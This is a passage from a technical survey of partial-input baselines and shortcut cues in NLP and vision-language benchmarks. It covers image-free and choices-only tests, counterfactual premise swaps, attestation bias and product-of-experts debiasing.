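The low scores on SQuAD 1.1 don't measure how much the models have memorized either. Many of its questions are too vague without the passage, such as one about when "the bridge" opened. A model that has memorized the right fact may also decline to answer because it can't identify the bridge. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each model replied "unanswerable", so their results can't separate caution from missing knowledge.

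### Recent models without the image

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with images removed. It used 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks for vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each question eight times without the image. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects. Most questions in both benchmarks are multiple choice, and guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

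Yuan and colleagues name two causes. Sometimes the wording of the question or the options leaves only one plausible answer, and sometimes the answer is a fact the model learned in training. They removed every question that the five models answered correctly more than half the time on average, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This eliminated 9,465 questions (40.7%). After two more filters, for questions too easy with the image and for faulty ones, only 15.7% of MMMU remained, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

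The cleaned benchmark ranks 27 models almost exactly as the original did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, but the average score is 20 points lower. Questions that don't need the image had therefore made the models look better at using images than they were. The ranking may have barely changed because the removed questions mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, which probably improve together with vision in recent models.

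*MIRAGE* (2026) defines a model's "mirage score" as its accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with the image. Frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when they had no image, and they often described an image that wasn't there and reasoned from the description. The mirage score was above 0.5 for every combination of model and benchmark, which means that accuracy without the image was larger than the gain from adding it.

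However, the ratio includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 35/55, or 64%. If the model guessed at random without the images, its mirage score would still be 31%. Mirage scores are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of options.

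Not every visual benchmark has the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that, without the image, six open models had accuracy between 1.5% and 9.4% on all phrasings of the questions in a benchmark that words each question several ways. Scores that low suggest that the questions don't come with a short list of options. Alternatively, the models may have refused to answer without an image, as the OLMo models may have done on SQuAD 1.1.

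A low score on a withheld-image test can also underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer, because a vision-language model may be worse at handling text alone. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA, a vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from. On school and college questions that never had an image, LLaVA did worse than Vicuna and was more overconfident. Training LLaVA to use images seems to have weakened its ability to answer from text.

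None of these scores measures how much a model relies on the missing input when it is available. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison as only indirect evidence of whether the model used the image.

### Multiple choice with only the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests the choice of the best continuation of a short description. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, by the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and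 a language model wrote the wrong ones.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger looked for three possible causes. To test for memorisation, they gave the models the question but made the options useless, for instance by printing the correct answer four times. A model could then name the right letter only by remembering it from training. The models hardly ever beat the baseline, so they had probably not memorised the letters. But this test would not detect a model that had memorised the text of the answer without its letter.

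Next they asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. If a model labeled several options true, it received credit as if it had guessed among them, so labeling two options true earned half a point if one was the right answer. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse than when given all four options together. The models were evidently comparing the options. Given three odd numbers and one even number, for example, a model might pick the even one.

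Finally, the models were asked to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as the choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. In a sample of 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 answered correctly this way, 43 of its questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those 43 (about 18) had the same meaning as the original. In the other cases, the model reached the right answer from a different question or from one that made no sense.

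Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not trained on. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options, it was right 51% of the time without the image or the question.

The last column below estimates k, the share of items whose answer can be identified from the options alone. The formula is the same as for SNLI, except that the number of options replaces the three used there for the number of labels.

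| Benchmark | Options | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | Estimated k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |

Two of these benchmarks are repaired versions of others in the table, and both have more bias than the originals. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which were meant to make guessing less successful. A trained classifier can presumably learn to recognise machine-written options, much as a classifier could recognise GPT-4's contradictions in natural language inference. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that was meant to have fewer shortcuts, but fine-tuning uncovered patterns that earlier tests with prompted models had missed.

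Fine-tuning raises Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41% when it is given only the answer options. Most models evaluated on the benchmark have not been trained on its options, so the 41% measures the data more than how such models behave.

### A flaw in the benchmark, or a skill

Chandak and colleagues consider it a basic flaw of multiple choice that a model can pick the right answer from the choices alone. A person who asks a chatbot a question wants it to produce an answer, but a multiple-choice test only requires it to tell a right answer from wrong ones. If a classifier can do this without the question, the score is poor evidence that a model can answer questions.

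Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, reply that some ways of succeeding without the question take real ability. They gave 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering raised accuracy in 15 of 36 model-benchmark combinations, compared with 25 of 36 when they also had the question. More reasoning helped only slightly.

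Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then sorted 180 reasoning traces from ARC by strategy. In some, the model used superficial cues, such as choosing the number 1.5 because it was the "messiest" option. More often, it recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements ("Spiders eat insects, not grass") or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed a question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time.

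These traces are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time, so the traces fit the answers, but a model could also pick an answer first and justify it afterwards. The models may also have memorized the questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger point out that no guessed question matched the original word for word, but a model that had seen a question in training could paraphrase it. This is a serious possibility for MMLU, since a later audit, *BenchMarker*, found about 45% of the sampled MMLU questions on the web.

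An example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger shows how fragile success from the choices alone can be. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the hidden question was which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

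### How BenchMarker separates the two

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic test. In its example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can, which is correct, because it is the only drink on the list, without considering what the question is about. It could also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of safely, conclude that the question is about recycling and choose the soda can for that reason.

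The test has three steps:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the options. They reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the original question.
2. Another language model judges whether the guessed question has the same meaning as the original.
3. The item counts as having a shortcut if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. A majority vote of the three models decides.

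On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models chose the right answer without seeing the question for 83% of items. After removing the cases in which they guessed the right question, BenchMarker counts only 6% as shortcuts. The shortcut figure is 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag.

The rule has a weakness, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. A model could pick the soda can as the odd one out and only then infer that the question is probably about recycling. BenchMarker would count this as harmless, although the model used a shortcut. Conversely, if a model rejects three options because they are false but then guesses the wrong question, BenchMarker reports a shortcut, although the model used knowledge. On 271 items, GPT-5's judgements agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared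 with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". But the human labels also depended only on whether the two questions matched, so they don't validate the rule itself.

The fall from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA is therefore probably weaker evidence of skill than it appears. Many of the benchmark's answer options are full sentences that repeat the subject of the question. A model can pick the true sentence from general knowledge and then easily guess the question, even if the question played no part in its choice.

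Whether it is a flaw that a model can infer the missing question from the answer options depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If it tests science knowledge, a model that infers the question and answers it correctly has shown some of that knowledge. But the same success is a problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model uses the evidence it is given. For example, if a model can infer an MMMU-Pro question and its answer without seeing the image, its success doesn't show whether it can read the image.

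Chandak and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by skill alone. Their model wasn't instructed to infer a question, and even much smaller classifiers scored above chance after training on the options. Classifiers that small are unlikely to be reconstructing exam questions, so some of the options must differ in style or content. BenchMarker's 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro doesn't contradict this, because its three models had not trained on either benchmark's options and might miss a pattern that a trained classifier would learn.

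### Answers without a list

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the multiple-choice options. In their method, which they call answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

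They tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98 when it had a reference answer and 0.72 when it did not. Multiple choice reached only 0.26. In most of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right option for a problem it could not solve without the options.

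The multiple-choice question "Which of the following is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers without its list of options, so Chandak and colleagues drop or rewrite questions that are not specific enough to have one answer. Matching answers by meaning also avoids a fault that extra options can introduce. BenchMarker found an MMLU-Pro question about a change in atomic number where the correct option was "zero" and GPT-4-Turbo had added "does not change" as a wrong one. The two mean the same thing, so a matcher would accept either.

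Free-form answers remove only the information in the options. A model can still answer a question about a diagram or a Wikipedia passage from memory, so benchmark builders would still need to test it without the evidence. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, already includes one test without the image and another without the question. Free-form answers would make the image-free result easier to interpret, because a model that has to write its own answers can't get a quarter of them right by picking letters at random.

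## Whether full-input models ignore the evidence

A partial-input model's success does not by itself show that full-input models trained on the same data ignore the evidence. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference data, says that such a result "suggests that models learn to exploit" the cues. But a hypothesis-only model had only the hypothesis to learn from, while a full-input model could also learn from the premise.

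Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model on a biased dataset to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student who can't see the relevant context, like a partial-input model, has to learn the cheat, but a student who sees everything, like a full-input model, may still learn to do the task properly.

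Accuracy alone can't show how much a full-input model relies on the premise. In one set of experiments, RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% when it also saw the premises. The extra 21 points must come from the premises. The full-input model could get the other 70 points by using the wording of the hypothesis, the premise, or both, and its score would be the same.

### Low scores on flawed data

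A partial-input model's failure also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built two versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because each hypothesis occurs once with every label, but a full-input model can read the answer from the premise.

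A premise-only model would expose that trick. The second version therefore splits the label between two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

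Each label occurs once in every row and column, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If the examples consist only of code words, both partial-input models score at chance, while a full-input model can score 100% by memorising nine combinations. The symmetric test set for FEVER is balanced in the same way, so its balance alone doesn't require a model to reason.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the model's earlier errors. For instance, it recognised "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when the extra word was "camera". In similar training examples, children smiled at a camera.

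Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the word looks useless to a person. I'm less sure, since someone who had read many photo captions might make the same guess. But it is still a guess, and a hypothesis-only test can't detect it.

Dataset builders still draw overly strong conclusions from weak partial-input scores. A hypothesis-only score should be compared with the majority baseline to test for artefacts. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models do much worse without the premise, and concludes from this drop that its data has no hypothesis-only artefacts. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that SNLI, which is known to have them, has none, because BERT loses 18 points there without the premise.

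### Rewriting the premise by hand

Researchers can test whether a full-input model uses the evidence by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI test examples so that the correct label changed, and kept the hypotheses the same. In one original premise, a girl is walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the rewritten premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

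They picked examples that were likely to contain artefacts. Either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple full-input classifier that mostly ignores word order had labelled each one correctly. They then tested a full-input RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary SNLI data:

| Accuracy after rewriting (%) | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
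| Old label: entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Old label: neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Old label: contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%. A model that went only by the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get almost everything wrong, so RoBERTa was using the premise. It scored similarly, 75% to 76%, on 300 examples from a related task, in which a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

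Some of the errors may be due to the labels rather than the model. A second person labelled the rewritten SNLI pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the reported Cohen's κ is 0.78. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy is about 12 points below that human agreement rate.

Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it got only 21 of the 50 examples (42%) right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa may have learned to treat the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as a sign of "neutral" even when the premise now states them. This is only a guess, because the published scores don't show which wrong answers it gave.

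One paper concludes that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score means that full-input models might be neglecting the context, but a further test is needed to determine whether they are.

### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar and colleagues automate the idea by borrowing premises from other examples. For natural language inference, their test works as follows:

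1. Run the trained model on ordinary pairs and set aside those that it labels neutral.
2. In each remaining pair, replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example and keep the hypothesis.
3. Run the model again and count the answers that change.

Attentiveness is the share of answers that change:

attentiveness = changed answers / non-neutral predictions

Suppose a model labels 300 of 900 pairs neutral. If 540 of its other 600 answers change after the swap, its attentiveness is 540/600, or 90%. The remaining 60 answers stay the same even though the relevant premise is gone. Elazar and colleagues repeat the swap with five random premises per pair and average the results.

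The first step is necessary because two unrelated sentences should normally be labeled "neutral". A model that already answered "neutral" should still give that answer, even if it uses both sentences. Other tasks have a similar default, such as "no answer" in reading comprehension.

Deleting the premise would be easier, but the result would be hard to interpret because the model's answer may only reflect how it handles input unlike anything in its training, as with Tsuchiya's blanked-out premises. Deletion can also make a model look better than it is. In fact-checking, for example, some models had learned to answer "not enough info" when evidence was missing.

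A random premise could happen to support or contradict the hypothesis, so Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped examples per dataset. The correct answer had changed in all 50 for MultiNLI and in 92% for VQA v2. They left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its swapped pairs. SNLI's captions mention the same few kinds of people, and its pairs are labeled as if both sentences describe the same scene, so a premise about a man at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person hiking with a big bag.

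### Attentiveness by dataset

Each text dataset in this table had up to 12 models, all trained on that dataset, and the visual ones had two. The task in PAWS is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in NLVR2 it is to judge whether a statement about two images is true.

| Dataset | Attentiveness, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 97.0–100 |
| MultiNLI | 46.9–81.8 |
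| PAWS | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 97.6–99.5 |
| VQA v2, image replaced | 63.6–65.1 |
| VQA v2, question replaced | 89.3–89.6 |
| NLVR2, images replaced | 93.3–95.9 |

MultiNLI has strong hypothesis-only bias, with one model reaching 61.7% from the hypotheses alone against a majority baseline of 35.4%. On RTE, the best hypothesis-only model was only 10.5 points above the baseline. With a few exceptions, full-input models were attentive to the evidence on datasets where partial-input models beat the baseline by less than 10 points, but only some were when the gain was larger.

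The main examples of models that use the evidence despite biased data come from reading comprehension, and I find them less convincing than the MultiNLI results. Models such as BERT have to select their answer from the passage, so however little they understand, they can't give the original answer when the passage is replaced with a random one that doesn't contain it. The measure of bias is also odd, because Elazar and colleagues report a question-only score of 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which is implausibly high if the model had to find the original answers without the passage.

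In the paper's VQA v2 results, replacing the image changed only about 65% of the answers, while replacing the question changed almost 90%. This suggests that the models are more attentive to text than to images, although the paper states the opposite. However, some unchanged answers are legitimate, because "no" can be correct for both images.

Larger models did not use the evidence more on MultiNLI. In five of the six model families, the large version scored lower than the base version. T5, a text-generating model from Google, scored 81.3% at base size and 71.5% at large size.

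RoBERTa-base changed its answer for 73% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs, the same percentage as Srikanth and Rudinger's average for rewritten SNLI premises. Yet Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models use the context, while Elazar and colleagues call models trained on MultiNLI inattentive. The two tests are not equivalent, because the model must give one particular new label when the premise is rewritten, but any different label will do when it is swapped. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about how to describe a model that follows the premise about three times out of four.

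### More demonstrations, less attention

Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without training it on the datasets, giving it instructions and zero to three solved examples per label. On MultiNLI, its attentiveness fell from 92.9% with no examples to 66.0% with one per label and 62.0% with three. Its accuracy on the ordinary test rose, so someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the examples helped.

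They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark during training. That could explain low attentiveness, but not why attentiveness falls when the prompt contains more examples, since GPT-3 would have memorised the benchmark whatever the prompt. Alternatively, the examples may have changed how GPT-3 applies the label "neutral". In MultiNLI, a neutral hypothesis is usually on the same topic as its premise, so the examples may have led GPT-3 not to use the label for unrelated sentences.

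Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained on more than 1,800 tasks with instructions, did not show this drop and stayed at about 99% with or without solved examples.

Training on swapped pairs raises attentiveness. When Elazar and colleagues added random-premise pairs labelled "neutral" to MultiNLI's training data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Putting such pairs in GPT-3's prompt raised its attentiveness only from 66.2% to 76.7% and lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%.

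### What a random premise can't reveal

T5 could have earned its near-perfect score without learning to compare the two sentences. Training on random premises teaches a model to check whether the sentences are about the same topic. A model could answer "neutral" when they aren't, and otherwise ignore the rest of the premise and answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". It would score 100% for attentiveness but fail on many of the rewritten premises, which stay on topic.

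Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share many words would also do well, because random pairs rarely share many. The test also excludes every neutral prediction, so it can't detect a model that answers "neutral" because of a word in the hypothesis.

The test can also be too harsh. A model given an unrelated premise may answer "contradiction" because the two sentences describe different events. It is using the premise, but if its original answer was also "contradiction", the test counts the answer as unchanged.

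Another approach is to change the cue and keep everything that should decide the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this for models that look for the decisive mistake in an AI agent's record. It moves one cue within the record but leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. Similarly, in an inference pair, one could replace "The shop is not open" with "The shop is closed". A model that then stops answering "contradiction" was relying on "not".

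### A premise that says almost nothing

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced every premise with "Something is happening.", which is normal English but contains almost no information. A trained RoBERTa model then correctly labeled 51.4% of 276 hypotheses from the easy part of SNLI and 28.1% of 285 from the hard part, a gap of 23.3 points.

An attentive model should answer "neutral" almost every time, because the premise settles nothing. It would then be right about a third of the time on both parts, and the gap would be close to zero. If a model instead follows the hypothesis in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its expected scores are:

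easy: k + (1 − k)/3

hard: (1 − k)/3

The difference between the two formulas is k, so the gap between the model's scores on the two parts is an estimate of how often it follows the hypothesis. With k at 23.3%, the formulas predict scores of 48.9% and 25.6%, close to the actual ones. The estimate assumes that RoBERTa uses the same cues as the classifier that defined the two parts.

With the real premises, RoBERTa got 98.9% of the easy examples right. Removing the information in the premise lowered its accuracy by 47.5 points, even though a hypothesis-only classifier can solve these examples. RoBERTa used the cues in the hypothesis some of the time, but they account for only part of its ordinary score. The 23.3% is also an estimate for a useless premise, and the model may depend less on the hypothesis when the premise contains something relevant.

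Ignatev and colleagues also tested two systems that turn the premise into an image and judge the hypothesis against it. These systems had smaller gaps, at 8.5 and 12.2 points. But an image generator has to produce a picture even when the premise is only "Something is happening". Both systems labeled most hypotheses as contradictions, perhaps because the hypotheses didn't fit the picture.

### Hypotheses the model remembers

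A large language model can ignore the premise even if it hasn't learned any artefact from an inference dataset. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) describes an "attestation bias", a tendency to say that a premise entails a hypothesis because the model would call the hypothesis true even without the premise. In one of the paper's examples, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", although the hypothesis is true.

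They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they kept the names in the premise but replaced its verb phrase with a random one, so that almost no premise entailed its hypothesis. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they believed the hypothesis. These are the figures for GPT-3.5:

| "Entailment" answers from GPT-3.5 (%) | Hypothesis it believes | Other hypotheses |
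|---|---|---|
| Original premises | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| Random premises | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Random premises, told to ignore whether statements are true | 39.0 | 17.6 |

The instruction made GPT-3.5 slightly more cautious about all hypotheses but left the gap almost unchanged. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. That is too few to explain a gap of 22.5 points, unless nearly all of them were paired with hypotheses GPT-3.5 labeled true.

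In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names and kept the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other place and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, but 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. The original names seem to help the model recall facts. McKenna and colleagues suggest that common names led to worse results than rare ones because having read a lot about a name makes it harder for the model to reason about new statements that contain it.

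This bias can make a benchmark score misleading. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where belief in the hypothesis pointed to the correct label, but only 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. The effect depends on the data. On RTE-1, an older inference dataset, PaLM's score fell by only 3.7 points between the two kinds of pair.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attestation bias resembles the success of hypothesis-only models but comes from pretraining rather than from a dataset's artefacts. The remedies also differ, because rewording a benchmark's hypotheses would remove give-away phrases but not facts the model learned in pretraining, such as that India exports rice.

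McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that does involve the premise. The models were more likely to answer "entailment" when the verb phrase in the hypothesis was more common in ordinary text than the one in the premise. This bias often leads to the right answer because specific words like "sprinting" tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, like "running". But relative frequency doesn't determine whether an inference is valid.

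Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern in inference datasets, and models relied on it more after training on those datasets. The pattern is a natural counterpart to Feng and colleagues' code words. It depends on how the two sentences compare, so a hypothesis-only test could reveal at most part of it.

### Tests on newer models

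Nobody seems to have published premise-swap results for a frontier model from 2026. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, which includes results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They built 6,000 inference pairs from templates, each with five features that tend to make GPT-5.1 answer "entailment", such as high word overlap and a hypothesis containing "might". Only a third of the pairs are labelled "entailment".

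The three models scored between 54.7% and 61.1%, and reasoning before answering added at most 2.3 points. The models scored higher when each pair had only three of the five features, and reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9%.

I doubt the low scores show that models ignore the premise. In the neutral pairs, the premise is about someone with a name like Alex, and the hypothesis is about what "he" might do. Sun and colleagues label such pairs neutral because the premise doesn't give Alex's gender. Most readers would assume that "he" is Alex, as SNLI's annotators did in similar cases, and would answer "entailment". A model that answered "entailment" for every neutral pair and got every other pair right would score only 66.7%.

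Recent work on fact-checking examines whether models use the evidence or rely on what they already know. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can settle many claims from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares a model's internal state just before a verdict with its state when it has to answer from general knowledge. The two states were closer on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, than on other data. This suggests that models relied more on memory for Climate-FEVER, but similar internal states are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

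*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses fabricated evidence that supports the wrong verdict. Its basic prompt instructs the model to use both the provided information and its internal knowledge. A model that rejects the false evidence is therefore following its instructions, so the test measures which source the model relies on more, not whether it processed the evidence.

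*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests legal reasoning by keeping the facts of a case and swapping the legal authority that the model has to apply, such as an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The verdict can stay the same even when the model applies the new authority, because two articles can lead to the same outcome. The study therefore gives most weight to cases where the correct verdicts differ.

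## Training methods that target the bias directly

A partial-input model can show which labels are predictable from the claim alone. Researchers also use such models in training to make a full-input model less likely to learn the same shortcut.

The usual method has two stages. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a deliberately limited "bias-only" model, which for claim-only bias would be a claim-only model. They then train the main model in combination with it, so that the main model gains little from learning patterns the bias-only model has already learned. At test time they use the main model alone. The method needs no new data and, unlike claim re-weighting on FEVER, no list of give-away phrases.

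### Product of experts

The best-known way to combine the two models is to multiply their probabilities for each label:

p_combined(y) ∝ p_bias(y | claim) × p_main(y | claim, evidence)

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training raises the combined probability of the correct label by adjusting only the main model.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let W be the biased features, such as the wording of the claim, and R everything else in the example. If W and R are independent once the label is known, then

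p(y | W, R) ∝ p(y | R) × p(W | y) ∝ p(y | R) × p(y | W) / p(y)

When all labels are equally common, p(y) is constant and drops out. The bias-only model supplies p(y | W), so the product fits the data best if the main model supplies p(y | R), the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the wording. The main model still reads the whole claim, because removing the wording would also remove the meaning.

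Suppose the main model is undecided and gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. The combined probabilities are then simply those of the bias-only model, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability:

| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label | Loss | Push towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| no bias-only model | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
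| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The last column is 1 minus the combined probability, which is how strongly the example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label. An example whose wording gives away the correct label has little effect because its loss is already low. One whose wording points to the wrong label pushes the score up 4.5 times as strongly.

The toy dataset from the beginning shows the effect on a single cue. Of its 80 claims with a negation, 60 are contradictions, so a well-calibrated claim-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.75 for all 80. The 60 contradictions each push the main model's score for that label up by 0.25, and the other 20 claims each push it down by 0.75, so both groups total 15 and cancel out. An undecided main model therefore learns nothing from the negation alone and can improve on these claims only by using something else that separates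 the 60 from the 20. In ordinary training, the same claims would push the score up by 40 and down by only 6.7.

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson train the bias-only model and the main model together instead of in two stages. They also propose debiased focal loss, which multiplies each example's ordinary loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 1, this is the re-weighting that Clark and colleagues use as a baseline.

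Neither setting balances the toy data exactly. With γ = 1, contradictions still make up 46% of the weight of the negated claims. With γ = 2, the value that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use by default, contradictions make up only 20%, so negation becomes evidence against contradiction.

### Gains on bias-reduced tests

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both methods on the symmetric set for FEVER and on the hard subsets of the inference datasets:

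| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary test: standard | Product of experts | Focal loss | Bias-reduced test: standard | Product of experts | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | 86.0 | 86.5 | 83.1 | 56.5 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| SNLI, InferSent | 84.2 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MultiNLI (mismatched), BERT | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 |

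The gain on FEVER is the largest, and accuracy on the ordinary development set does not fall. By the rough formula applied earlier to NSMN, the upper bound on the share of symmetric groups in which BERT follows the claim fell from 65% to 51%, which is still high. The debiased models' losses on individual examples also correlated less with those of the bias-only model, which is more direct evidence than accuracy that they rely less on the bias.

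Clark and colleagues ran a more controlled test by planting a cue in MultiNLI. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis. In the first version, the token usually matched the correct label in training but was random in the test set. In the second, it matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label. In the third, another token at the end of the hypothesis indicated whether the first was reliable, but the bias-only model had no access to that second token.

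| Accuracy with random test tokens (%) | Token usually right | Token usually wrong | Reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Re-weighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Random tokens in training too | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

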